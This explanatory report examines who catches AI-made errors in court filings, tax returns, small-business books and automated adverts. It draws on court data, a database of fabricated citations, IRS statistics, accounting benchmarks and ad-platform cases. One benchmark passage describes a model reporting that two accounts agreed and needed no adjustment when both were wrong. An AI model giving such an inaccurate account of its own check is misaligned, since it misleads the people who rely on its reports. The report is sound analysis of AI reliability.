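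Preparers were reliable at choosing between standard and itemized deductions, but tax software does that automatically. Someone who switches from an untrained preparer to software may therefore lose very little checking and could end up with a more accurate return. Someone who switches from an accountant probably loses more of it, particularly when claiming a credit with complicated rules.

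## Court records: errors found after people file without a lawyer

Court filings are easier to study than wills or contracts because they are public and both the judge and the opponent have a reason to read them. Federal court records show how many people now sue without a lawyer and what happens to their cases. The records are a less reliable guide to how many errors the filings contain, because judges write only about the errors they notice.

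### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From fiscal year 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant, someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, which ended ten months after ChatGPT's release. It then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

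The growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, who brought 39,167 cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the yearly average before ChatGPT, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

The increase was also largest where plaintiffs have a lot to write. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%, while the share in intellectual property cases barely changed from 3%. Filings did not increase in California's small claims courts, where a claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. The paper's economic model predicts roughly this pattern if AI makes drafting easier.

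Vermont's federal court is an extreme example. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide their overdue applications. They had shared instructions online. One Reddit guide that Shah and Levy reproduce told readers to draft the petition with Microsoft's Copilot, then pay a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it.

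Other things also changed between 2022 and 2025, so Zhang and colleagues compared non-prisoners' cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Most prisoners can't use chatbots, but a change in how court clerks record cases, for example, would affect both groups. By fiscal 2025, the self-represented share had risen 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners. The two groups were already converging slightly before ChatGPT because the prisoners' share was slowly falling. Removing that trend leaves a difference of 5.7 points.

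About 90% of prisoners already had no lawyer, so that share had little room to rise, which weakens the comparison. The rise is still larger among non-prisoners when the researchers compare odds instead of percentages. A bigger weakness is that the method can't rule out other causes that affected only people outside prison, so Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

### Whether AI explains it

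Shah and Levy also ran 200 randomly chosen complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 1% of those from 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the increase the original paper attributes to AI has other likely causes. Households owed a record amount by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also dropped or froze much of its consumer protection and civil rights enforcement, which may have left people to sue for themselves.

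The debt explanation fits the records poorly. People sued over debts are defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. According to the response, the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, but in the official filing counts that Zhang and colleagues used, it stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, including during the recession.

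Reduced federal enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause. More than half of the rise in the overall share came before October 2024, under the previous administration. But in the comparison with prisoners, only 1.5 of the 6.6 points had appeared by then. Policy changes in 2025 and the much wider use of chatbots that year could each account for a good part of the rest.

In its response, Georgetown Law also questions the reliability of the detector, Pangram, because its benchmark did not cover legal text and such tools have wrongly flagged people who write English as a second language. Shah and Levy partly address this with their own sample of 800 complaints filed from 2019 to 2022. Pangram flagged only one, so it seldom misidentifies ordinary legal prose as AI-written. But lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints, so the test is weaker evidence that Pangram is accurate for plaintiffs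 with limited English.

The response wrongly says the sample contains only filings by self-represented people. The sample also includes filings by people with lawyers, so the 18% is not the rate among people without lawyers, which is probably higher. State courts, which hear most US cases, may have even more AI-written filings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases.

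AI very likely explains some of the increase. Nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### How complaints written with AI fare

Of the three filing studies, only *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares outcomes for complaints that look AI-written with outcomes for those that don't. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, mostly about civil rights, on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. The study flagged complaints that scored above a cut-off. Some complaints filed before ChatGPT existed also scored that high, so the flagged group must include some that people wrote without AI. With the pre-ChatGPT rate subtracted, about 14% of recent complaints not written on a court form appear to be AI-drafted.

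The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%). Few cases reached a clear judgment. Of those that did, plaintiffs won three of 47 in the flagged group and 28 of 333 in the other, which is too few to show a difference.

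The study can't show that AI's mistakes got these cases dismissed. The score measures style, and nobody checked whether the flagged complaints contained more errors. Most of the dismissals are coded "other", which gives no reason. Many recent cases are still open, so the figures could change.

The flagged group also had a larger share of people suing for the first time in the sample (79.4%, compared with 70.2% of the others), and beginners might lose more often with any drafting tool. By making complaints easier to draft, AI may also bring in weak cases that people would once have abandoned. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may encourage this by agreeing with users who think they have been wronged. That would also be an AI error, but in the advice to sue rather than in the complaint, so correcting the citations wouldn't help.

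After his divorce, a Minnesota man named Donald Sauve sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge. A federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month because it had no jurisdiction. Three months later he tried again with ChatGPT and Claude, and The Decoder reports that the court dismissed the new, typed complaint as well. A database would count the second case as a dismissed AI-drafted complaint, even though the court had also dismissed the complaint he wrote without AI.

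Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within six months, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Georgetown Law's response is right that these figures don't show cases getting weaker. The figures also don't contradict Cohen-Sasson, because about 18% of the finished cases in the main comparison were flagged, and a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among those cases would raise the overall rate by only 1.3 points.

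### How a court catches an invented case

A fabricated citation normally includes a case name, a court and a page number, so anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the case exists. The opponent's lawyer has the most to gain from checking. In one federal case in Florida, the defendant asked the court to punish the plaintiff for citing authorities that the defendant could not find, and the court could not find them either.

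Judges and their law clerks also look up cases when they prepare a ruling. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court reported that it could find almost none of the case law cited in a self-represented litigant's brief. It decided the appeal on its merits anyway and added a warning about AI.

If the court takes the matter further, it usually issues an order to show cause, which tells the person to explain why they should not be punished. It can do this because people who sign their own federal filings certify, as lawyers do, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A good explanation helps, as it did in the Florida court, where the magistrate recommended no penalty because the plaintiff had no lawyer, had tried to correct the citations and had dropped the case. Another self-represented plaintiff, in northern California, had to pay $500 after such an order.

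Courts show less sympathy to lawyers than to people who file without one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, which offers free tools for checking citations against court records, so people without a lawyer can do much of this check before filing if they know they should.

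Looking up the citations in a court filing misses overruled cases and omissions, as it does in tests of AI tools. Federal judges must read self-represented people's filings generously and often overlook technical defects, but it is not their job to build the plaintiff's case, so they are unlikely to add a claim that a chatbot left out.

Judges can also introduce AI errors. The main database of such errors has a January 2026 entry on a judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose use of AI produced four fabricated cases.

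### What the database of fabricated citations includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept that database since April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and some in which AI use was never confirmed. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easier to get. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

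The most recent count by type of litigant comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the database on 12 October. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives nearly the same split for June.

These shares don't show whether lawyers or self-represented people make more such errors per filing, because lawyers file far more documents and nobody knows how many of either group's filings used AI. They do show that having a lawyer doesn't guarantee these errors will be caught, since hundreds of lawyers filed invented material they were supposed to have checked.

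Of the 50 entries examined from mid to late January 2026, 30 involved self-represented people, 18 involved lawyers, and the other two involved a judge and a prosecutor. An entry can list more than one kind of error.

| Kind of error | Entries, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A court decision that does not exist | 47 |
| A real source misdescribed | 16 |
| An invented quotation | 11 |
| A decision that a later court had overturned | 2 |

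Invented cases, the easiest error to check, appear in nearly every entry, while overturned cases appear in almost none. AI may invent cases more often than it cites overturned ones, but the database is designed to collect invented material. A court that spots an overturned case may also ignore it, as it would have done before AI. The table therefore shows what courts write about and is a poor guide to what the filings got wrong.

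Courts were fairly lenient with the 30 self-represented people. Fifteen got a warning, sometimes along with another measure, and seven entries list no penalty. Two had to pay money. The harshest result was a recommendation in Texas to dismiss a woman's case for good. From the second half of 2023 to March 2026, at least 24 self-represented people in the United States faced a monetary sanction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

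Judges referred two of the 18 lawyers to a bar association for possible discipline and ordered others to take training or tell their clients about the errors. Vaquill found a payment in 158 of the 587 US entries for lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These figures include awards of the other side's legal fees. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been less severe if she had been more forthcoming.

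### How many errors the database misses

Charlotin doesn't think the total is large. The 885 US entries for self-represented people cover all courts over more than three years. Even if every one came from a federal case filed in fiscal 2025, they would amount to about 2% of the 41,490 self-represented cases that year. Either invented citations are rare or courts usually don't mention them.

Courts do not appear to record every AI error in these filings. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas judge warned a self-represented plaintiff about AI without establishing whether his brief contained anything invented. Charlotin checked the brief with citation-checking software he had built and found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. A judge who is about to dismiss a case for lack of jurisdiction has no need to look up its citations, and one who does find a false citation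 may not mention it in the ruling.

The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, which is plausible because models have improved on legal benchmarks. Judges may also have stopped writing about the problem because it no longer surprises them. The latest figures will rise as Charlotin adds decisions he missed. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, which is more than the 117 fourth-quarter decisions, so some of the additions were older.

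If the decline is real, there are fewer invented cases, but not necessarily fewer errors. Current models more often leave something out, and omissions would rarely appear in this database.

Court records also don't show bad advice that never leads to a filing. A chatbot might tell a tenant that she has no claim, or that she has two years to sue when she has only one. If she never files, a judge has nothing to review. The same is true when someone accepts a poor settlement because a chatbot undervalued the case.

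### Who pays for the checking

When a lawyer finds a false citation before filing, the client pays for the lawyer's time. Once the citation is filed, people who didn't choose to use the AI tool also have to pay. The opponent pays a lawyer to search for the nonexistent case and tell the court about it, and taxpayers pay the judge's staff to repeat the search. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned that invented cases waste the court's and the opponent's time and money, and can harm the reputation of judges falsely named as their authors.

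Opponents seldom get this money back. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, and only one of the 30 self-represented people in the January entries had to pay the other side's costs. A court may reasonably hesitate to impose a large bill on somebody who didn't know a chatbot could invent a case, but that leaves the opponent paying for an error that a one-minute search could have prevented.

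Courts have extra work beyond dealing with invented cases. Sauve's second lawsuit came with 50 additional filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of supposed precedents. Court staff had to read and catalogue each filing before Judge Patrick Schiltz could dismiss the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz ordered that any future filings from Sauve be shredded.

Few plaintiffs go that far, but filings have increased in ordinary cases too. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record everything the parties and the court file in a case. The number of entries per court in the first six months of self-represented cases was 158% higher in spring 2025 than before ChatGPT, mostly because there were more cases. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. They also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, so parties with lawyers are filing more too.

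Courts are receiving more documents, but self-represented cases still take about as long as they did before the pandemic. Judges and clerks may be working harder or spending less time on each filing, and the docket data can't show which. If they are spending less time, courts could catch a smaller share of errors. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), judges complain that invented citations distract them from the merits.

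The person who filed the document can lose money or credibility too. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win after citing invented cases because they were right on the merits. A self-represented person with a good claim might also win despite a false citation, but would have a harder time if the judge struck out the whole filing and there was no lawyer to write a new one.

### What disclosure and certification rules add

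Some courts have tried to return the job of checking to the person who files. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a statement on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's state courts discourage such rules, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring both lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The court decided not to adopt the rule.

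Disclosing AI use helps the judge decide which filings to check first, but only if people are honest. It also becomes less useful as AI use spreads, because if every filing is labeled, the labels don't help the judge choose.

Certification adds little legal force, since people already vouch for a filing by signing it. It is mainly useful as a timely reminder. A self-represented person who didn't know that AI can invent cases might look up the citations after reading the certificate. But the same person could read an AI-written argument carefully, miss its errors because they don't know the law, and honestly certify it as accurate.

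Requiring people to produce their sources is more promising. In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, a Montana judge ordered a self-represented man to file a hard copy of every authority he cited. He couldn't print a genuine copy of a case that doesn't exist, so he would discover an invented case before the court did. The order would not reveal that a case had been overturned, and a long brief could require hundreds of printed pages. Requiring a link to each case in a free public database would catch most of the same errors without the printing.

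### Documents without a judge or an opponent

Catching these errors depends on somebody reading the document soon after it is written, with a reason to look for mistakes. Most legal documents that people make with AI are never filed in court. The other party to a contract reads it but has no reason to point out a faulty clause that works in their favour. Somebody who receives a demand letter based on an invented law may ignore it, pay, or ask a lawyer, and only a lawyer is likely to expose the error.

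A will may have no critical reader until its author has died. If a missing witness signature makes the will invalid, the probate court may notice, but the author can no longer sign a new one. When a court reads a bad contract or will after a dispute begins, it can decide who bears the loss, but that is much less useful than correcting the document before anyone signs it.

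## Tax and bookkeeping records: errors found after people file by software

A tax return is checked much sooner than a will. The IRS runs every US federal return through computer checks, and later compares it with what employers and banks have reported. In the year to September 2025, the IRS processed 162.8 million individual returns, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Taxpayers filed about 66 million of these online themselves, and paid preparers filed 86.7 million electronically. The figures on errors combine both groups, so they show what the IRS catches but not how accurate tax software is.

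### Following a wrong figure through the checks

Suppose a single woman photographs her wage form, and her tax software reads $48,200 as $42,800. Her return leaves out $5,400 of income, so at a 12% tax rate she pays $648 too little.

The software looks for blanks and contradictions, so it doesn't flag $42,800, which is a plausible wage. A program could compare that figure with her Social Security wages, which the form still lists as $48,200. But the two often differ legitimately, because money paid into a workplace retirement plan usually counts towards Social Security wages and not towards wages subject to income tax. The software then uses the wrong wage to calculate her tax, though its arithmetic is correct.

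When she files, IRS computers accept or reject the return, usually within a day or two. They reject it if, for example, her name doesn't match her Social Security number. A rejected return doesn't count as filed, so an error found here is easy to fix. The computers don't compare her wages with her employer's figure at this point, so they accept the return.

The IRS next looks for what it calls math errors before it pays any refund. These include bad arithmetic, figures copied incorrectly between lines, and credits above the legal limit. It sent roughly one math-error notice for every 113 returns it processed. On returns for 2024, about half of the errors involved income totals or the tax calculation, and only 2% involved filing status. Her return adds up, so she gets no notice.

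A notice is useful only if the taxpayer can understand it. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, says a law Congress passed in late 2025 makes math-error notices significantly clearer.

Her employer also sent the IRS a copy of the wage form, one of 4.5 billion such reports it received that year. A matching program called the Automated Underreporter compares these reports with people's returns and should find the missing $5,400. The IRS usually sends a letter a year or more after filing, by which time she may have used the same software again. It may never send her one, because the program has the equivalent of 1,428 full-time staff and its average case brings in nearly $6,000 in tax and interest, far more than the $648 she owes.

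If the missing $5,400 had been cash from cleaning houses, the IRS would have had nothing to match against the return, and probably only an audit would have found it. The IRS audited about one in 450 returns with incomes between $25,000 and $50,000 for tax year 2021, the latest year for which the three years it generally has to demand more tax have passed.

| Check | Usual timing | Latest yearly volume | What it tends to miss |
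|---|---|---|---|
| Tax software | While the user fills in the return | About 66 million returns filed online by taxpayers | Plausible wrong figures and facts the user never mentions |
| Electronic filing test | A day or two after filing | 152.5 million returns | Most wrong amounts |
| Math-error check | Before the IRS pays a refund | 1.44 million notices | Errors that leave the return consistent |
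| Matching program | A year or more after filing | 987,460 cases | Income and expenses that nobody else reports |
| Audit | Within about three years | 497,621 audits, including businesses | Errors on the returns the IRS doesn't select |

### How much depends on outside information

The IRS estimates that people misreport 1% of income when an employer both reports it and withholds tax from it. The figure is 6% when someone else reports the income but withholds nothing, and 55% when few or no outsiders report it, as with a sole trader's earnings.

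These percentages come from tax years 2014 to 2016, the same years GAO uses for this comparison. In its projections for 2022, the IRS again found that people comply more when a third party reports their income, and most when tax is also withheld. But those projections carry forward people's earlier behaviour, so they can't show whether chatbots have changed compliance.

The percentages measure how much income people fail to report, not how much of it the IRS catches. Much of the 55% is probably deliberate, since people know that the IRS can see their wages but not their cash. A chatbot that misreads a form does so by accident, and could omit wages as easily as cash payments.

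Whether the IRS catches an honest mistake depends mainly on whether it has its own copy of the figure. It has one for wages and bank interest, but not for the cost of a home office or the business share of a phone bill. The matching program could therefore catch many of an AI tool's errors in wages but almost none of its errors in expenses.

### Errors that cost the taxpayer money

If the woman had instead earned $42,800 and the software had entered $48,200, she would have overpaid by $648. This error would pass the first three checks just as easily, and because the matching program looks mainly for income missing from returns, probably nobody would tell her.

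Audits don't help much either. Only about 3% of the audits the IRS closed in the year (16,158) ended in a refund, and corporations received three-quarters of the money.

A missed tax break is even harder to find. If a mother never tells the software that her son lived with her for most of the year, the return gives the IRS no reason to think she qualifies for head-of-household status. She generally has three years to claim the money back, but first she has to learn she was owed it. She might find out if she switches to software with better questions or hires an accountant who looks at her old returns.

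The math-error check can work in a taxpayer's favour when the return shows the mistake, for example if she adds up her withholding wrongly. Such mistakes account for a small part of what people can lose by filing a bad return.

### What AI does inside tax software

Intuit has not used language models to calculate taxes in TurboTax. It told AARP for the 2025 season that this was partly to avoid hallucinations, and in March 2026 it still thought the models could not process taxes. TurboTax's AI explains the tax calculation engine's result and searches the return for problems.

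H&R Block's assistant, AI Tax Assist, answers customers' questions using OpenAI's technology and material selected by tax professionals. One of the company's directors told AARP that the assistant should tell customers when it has no suitable material. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the software detecting that suitable material is missing.

Since then, Intuit has given AI more of the work that comes before the calculation. Intuit (2025) said in November that customers with simple taxes who answered questions during the year could have up to 80% of their return ready by tax time. Accounting Today's *Intuit infuses Credit Karma, TurboTax with AI agents* describes tools that sort income into categories and organize an untidy spreadsheet into business expenses. An Intuit executive stressed that the AI doesn't file automatically and the customer makes the final decision.

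Intuit launched Credit Karma Tax, a free federal filing service, in October 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*, reports that the service can fill in parts of a return from financial data Intuit already holds and offers AI tools before, during and after filing. Nothing in these announcements suggests that a language model now calculates the tax.

Importing a wage form directly from the employer avoids the misread digit in the earlier example, and data from a linked bank account could reveal interest that the customer forgot. The IRS is already good at catching these errors. Sorting expenses is riskier. If a model puts a family phone bill under business costs, the engine will correctly calculate a deduction the customer isn't entitled to. No outsider reports phone bills to the IRS, so only the customer or an auditor is likely to notice. The new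 tools may therefore reduce the errors that the IRS would have found anyway and leave more of those it is unlikely to catch without an audit, though nobody has published figures to settle this.

An experiment on company tax filings gives some support to keeping the rules separate from the AI. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in the records of invented Brazilian companies and compared how well AI agents and fixed rules found them. They priced each missed error at the legal penalty, in many cases multiplied by an assumed chance of an audit, and each false alarm at 250 reais of an accountant's time.

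With clean scans of the companies' documents, the average loss per company was 108 reais using the strongest set of fixed rules and 5,699 using the best AI agent. With poor scans, the average losses were 4,937 and 5,986 reais. The loss from the rules rose so much because their text-recognition software could no longer read the pages properly. In a later round, the cheapest arrangement used an AI model only to transcribe each page and used the rules for everything else.

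Theodoro and Theodoro call that later round exploratory because one of its validity checks failed, and real companies make messier mistakes than invented ones. Still, in the best arrangement, AI reads the documents and fixed code applies the law, much like the traditional division of work in tax software.

When a chatbot prepares the whole return, no tax calculation engine works out the figures unless the chatbot is connected to one. If the filer types the chatbot's answers into tax software, the software recalculates the tax and removes most arithmetic errors. If the filer prints and mails the forms, the IRS's math-error check may be the first time anything other than a language model does the arithmetic.

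The IRS would correct a wrong tax calculation, but it would usually miss a wrong filing status or an expense that the chatbot should have rejected. Chatbots have made both calculation and filing status errors in tests. The IRS counted 289,749 math errors under "tax calculation" on 2024 returns, many of them presumably from the 10.3 million individual returns that still arrive on paper. A rise in that count could be an early sign that people are filing returns with tax calculated by chatbots.

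### Reported errors from AI

Nobody knows how many errors AI has caused on real tax returns. The IRS's published figures group math errors by the part of the return they affect, such as the child tax credit, not by the tool that produced the return. The latest figures end in September 2025, before the 2026 filing season, and most of the matching letters for that season's returns will probably go out in 2027.

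In June 2024, the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, told taxpayers not to rely solely on AI advice, Shaw reports in *Do Not ‘Solely Rely’ on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate*. Collins cited a Washington Post test of the TurboTax and H&R Block assistants. One question was where a student from California should file if she went to college in Arizona. H&R Block's assistant said both states, though the correct answer would depend on where she had income. TurboTax's gave general information about renters' credits, filing extensions and the definition of a full-time student.

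Collins cited a test, not mistakes found on people's returns. Intuit told Shaw it had improved its chatbot since the test. H&R Block said its reviews of customers' conversations didn't suggest a significant number of wrong or irrelevant answers, but it gave no figures.

The other evidence is anecdotal. The best-documented case is still Joshua Youngblood's client with the unreported crypto income. Youngblood says his business is picking up, according to Shibu. He makes his living from people in trouble with the IRS, so he would see the failures and not the successes. Tax experts also told Bloomberg that chatbots misread digits on documents and apply outdated rules.

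Some users are happy with the results. Martijn Lancee, an AI consultant, had Claude turn his bank statements and bills into a spreadsheet, which he thought was much better than the previous year's. He checked it himself, then sent it to his accountant for a second check.

Paul Prina of Boston used ChatGPT to work out the estimated tax on an investment account instead of calling his accountant. If the figure was too low, he may find out when he prepares his annual return. Satisfied users are weak evidence that the tools are accurate, because someone with an undiscovered error would be satisfied too.

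### How bookkeeping errors carry forward

A small business's tax return depends on its books, the running record of what it earned, spent, owns and owes. Nobody outside the business normally receives the books every month, so a wrong entry can stay in them for a long time. Each month also starts with the previous month's balances, so an error in those balances can carry forward.

In one task from a test described in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), an invented law firm had paid contract attorneys $23,500 to work on a case. The firm had recorded the payment as an ordinary expense, but should have recorded it as an asset because it could recover the cost later. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 compared the list of recoverable costs with the matching account in the books. Both showed zero because the $23,500 was missing from both, but the model reported that they agreed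 and that the books needed no adjustment.

If nobody corrects it, that entry makes the firm's profit $23,500 too low this year. If the firm recovers the money next year and records it as new income, next year's profit will be too high by the same amount. The two errors cancel out over time, but the accounts for both years are wrong, and probably the tax returns too. An error such as entering a supplier's bill twice doesn't cancel out, and the firm's recorded debts stay too high until somebody removes the duplicate.

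AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the accounting-software company Penrose, measured how such errors build up. Penrose had AI models close a year of monthly books for a real software company and compared their results with those of human accountants. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the models were within 1% of the accountants after the first month and then got worse. Mistakes carried over from month to month would explain the decline. But the test covered only one company, the models are now well over a year old, and Penrose has a commercial interest in showing what general models can't do.

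Benchek and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on 160 tasks. The tasks were separate and set at a single month-end, so the results can't show whether errors still build up over a year. The researchers work for Mercor, which tests AI models, and Ramp, which sells finance software.

No model was reliable. Each model tried every task eight times, and the most consistent one, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. For 58% of the tasks, no model got a fully right answer on any attempt. The researchers had picked tasks that earlier models did badly on, so the scores would be higher on a typical month's work. The models also couldn't ask questions when a document was unclear, as a bookkeeper would.

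The leading models usually found the right documents but misinterpreted them. For example, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The resulting entry would balance, so an arithmetic check would not flag it.

Scores also depend on the spending limit. Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50, when it used about $32 per attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% at the $1 limit. A small business can't tell from a model's name how much is being spent on computing in its bookkeeping software.

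AI does better on simpler work. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that leading models beat outsourced accountants at categorizing 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Digits sells bookkeeping software, but independent accountants set the correct answers. Another software company, DualEntry, tested 19 general models on 101 kinds of accounting work, and the best was right 77.3% of the time, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that no model scored above 85% in a later round.

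These results conflict less than they seem to, because choosing a category for a payment is much easier than working out whether a client will have to pay it back. Even on the easier task, a tool that sorted 98% of 2,000 transactions correctly would leave 40 wrong entries, and the owner wouldn't know which ones they were.

### Who finally finds a bookkeeping error

The owner's best check is to compare the books with the bank statement. If a payment is missing or the software recorded it twice, the balances won't match. This check can't reveal a payment in the wrong category, such as the law firm's $23,500, because the money left the account either way.

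Outsiders look at a business's books only when they have a reason to, and the tax authority seldom looks. For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.1% of partnerships and 0.1% of S corporations, a common form of small company whose owners pay the tax on its profits. Larger companies pay outside auditors to examine their accounts, but most small businesses don't have to. These auditors test samples and concentrate on large amounts, so they could miss a run of small errors.

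A bank may ask for a business's accounts when the owner applies for a loan. By then an error in them may be years old, and the person who could have explained the entry may have left or forgotten. If the error makes the business look weaker than it is, the bank may refuse the loan without looking for the cause.

The buyer of a business probably reads its books most carefully, because the price often depends on profit. If a business sells for four times its yearly profit, an error that overstates profit by $23,500 would cost the buyer $94,000, so the buyer's accountants will look hard for it. An error that understates profit by the same amount would cost the seller $94,000, and the buyer has no reason to mention it.

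## Advertising records: who stops a false claim in an automated advert

A false advert mainly harms the people who believe it. When AI makes a mistake in a contract or tax return, the customer using it often bears the loss and so has some reason to look for mistakes, but an advertiser whose AI exaggerates may sell more. Competitors have a reason to complain because they may lose those sales.

### What an agency checked before publication

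A careful agency asked the client to prove each factual claim before the advert ran. Its lawyers checked that the client had permission to use the photographs, music and faces, and that the advert followed any special rules for products such as medicines or alcohol. Smaller agencies often had no lawyer and checked less.

Under the UK advertising code, a business must hold documentary evidence for its objective claims before it publishes them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also requires a reasonable basis beforehand, which for health claims usually means scientific evidence. A business can break either rule without intending to mislead anyone.

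Agencies can share liability for a false claim. The FTC looks at how much an agency contributed to a deceptive advert and whether it knew, or should have known, that the claim was deceptive. The UK code puts the main responsibility on the advertiser but also binds agencies. An agency that doesn't ask for proof therefore takes a risk.

### What Meta and Google now automate

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to let businesses fully automate their adverts by the end of 2026. According to Verdict, a business would upload a product image and set a budget, and Meta's AI would produce the pictures, video and text.

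Meta now has much of this in place. In June 2026 it announced an "end-to-end" suite for which advertisers provide only context and guidance (Hale, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, 2026). Advantage+, Meta's name for its automated campaign settings, still asks for an objective, a budget, a country and some material. The system then decides who sees which version of the advert, where, and at what price (Rijo, *Explaining Advantage+*, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) reports that a newer studio makes several versions of the same video with different captions and text overlays.

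Google's automated Performance Max campaigns crop images and rewrite text. Another Google format, Dynamic Search Ads, takes material from the advertiser's website and writes a headline to suit the person's search.

### Following one false claim

Suppose a small British company sells magnesium capsules. The owner approves one text, "Magnesium capsules, 120 for £14, free delivery." The advertising system then writes several variants, including "Fall asleep faster with magnesium." British food adverts may make only health claims that appear on an official register. The register allows a claim that magnesium helps reduce tiredness, but not one about falling asleep. An agency that knew the supplement rules would probably have cut the line.

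The owner has the first chance to notice a false claim, if she sees that version of the advert at all. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its Meta adverts that nobody at the company had made. It appeared because an account update had switched on an AI feature. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, also describes how the agency Exverus found translated text and generated images in campaigns where nobody had enabled those features. Exverus pulled the live adverts to remove the changes.

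Switching off Meta's AI features doesn't always work. The agency Formada Social complained that the features came back on when it copied approved adverts, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). Meta told Marketing Brew that advertisers can opt out of AI testing at any time in their account settings.

The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* relays a Business Insider investigation in which all eight advertisers and agency executives interviewed said they routinely corrected the output of Meta's AI. The outdoor retailer REI drew a public backlash over an Instagram advert showing a bike with two handlebars. These complaints don't give an error rate, and Meta says millions of advertisers find its tools valuable. Most of the complaints are about pictures that look wrong. A false but plausible claim about sleep is harder to spot,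 and someone who sells magnesium may well believe it. The owner could ask the UK regulator's advice team, which answered 4,343 individual queries in 2025, but only about wording she has seen and doubts.

The platform is the next possible check, since Meta and Google both screen adverts automatically. Google's checks failed in December 2024, when a search advert for Phlo, an online clinic, ran with the headline "Weight loss Injections". All weight-loss injections in the UK are prescription-only medicines, which nobody may advertise to the public. According to the ruling by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK regulator, in *Phlo Technologies Ltd*, Phlo said that Google's Dynamic Search Ads had generated the headline, and Google replied that the advert broke Google's own policies.

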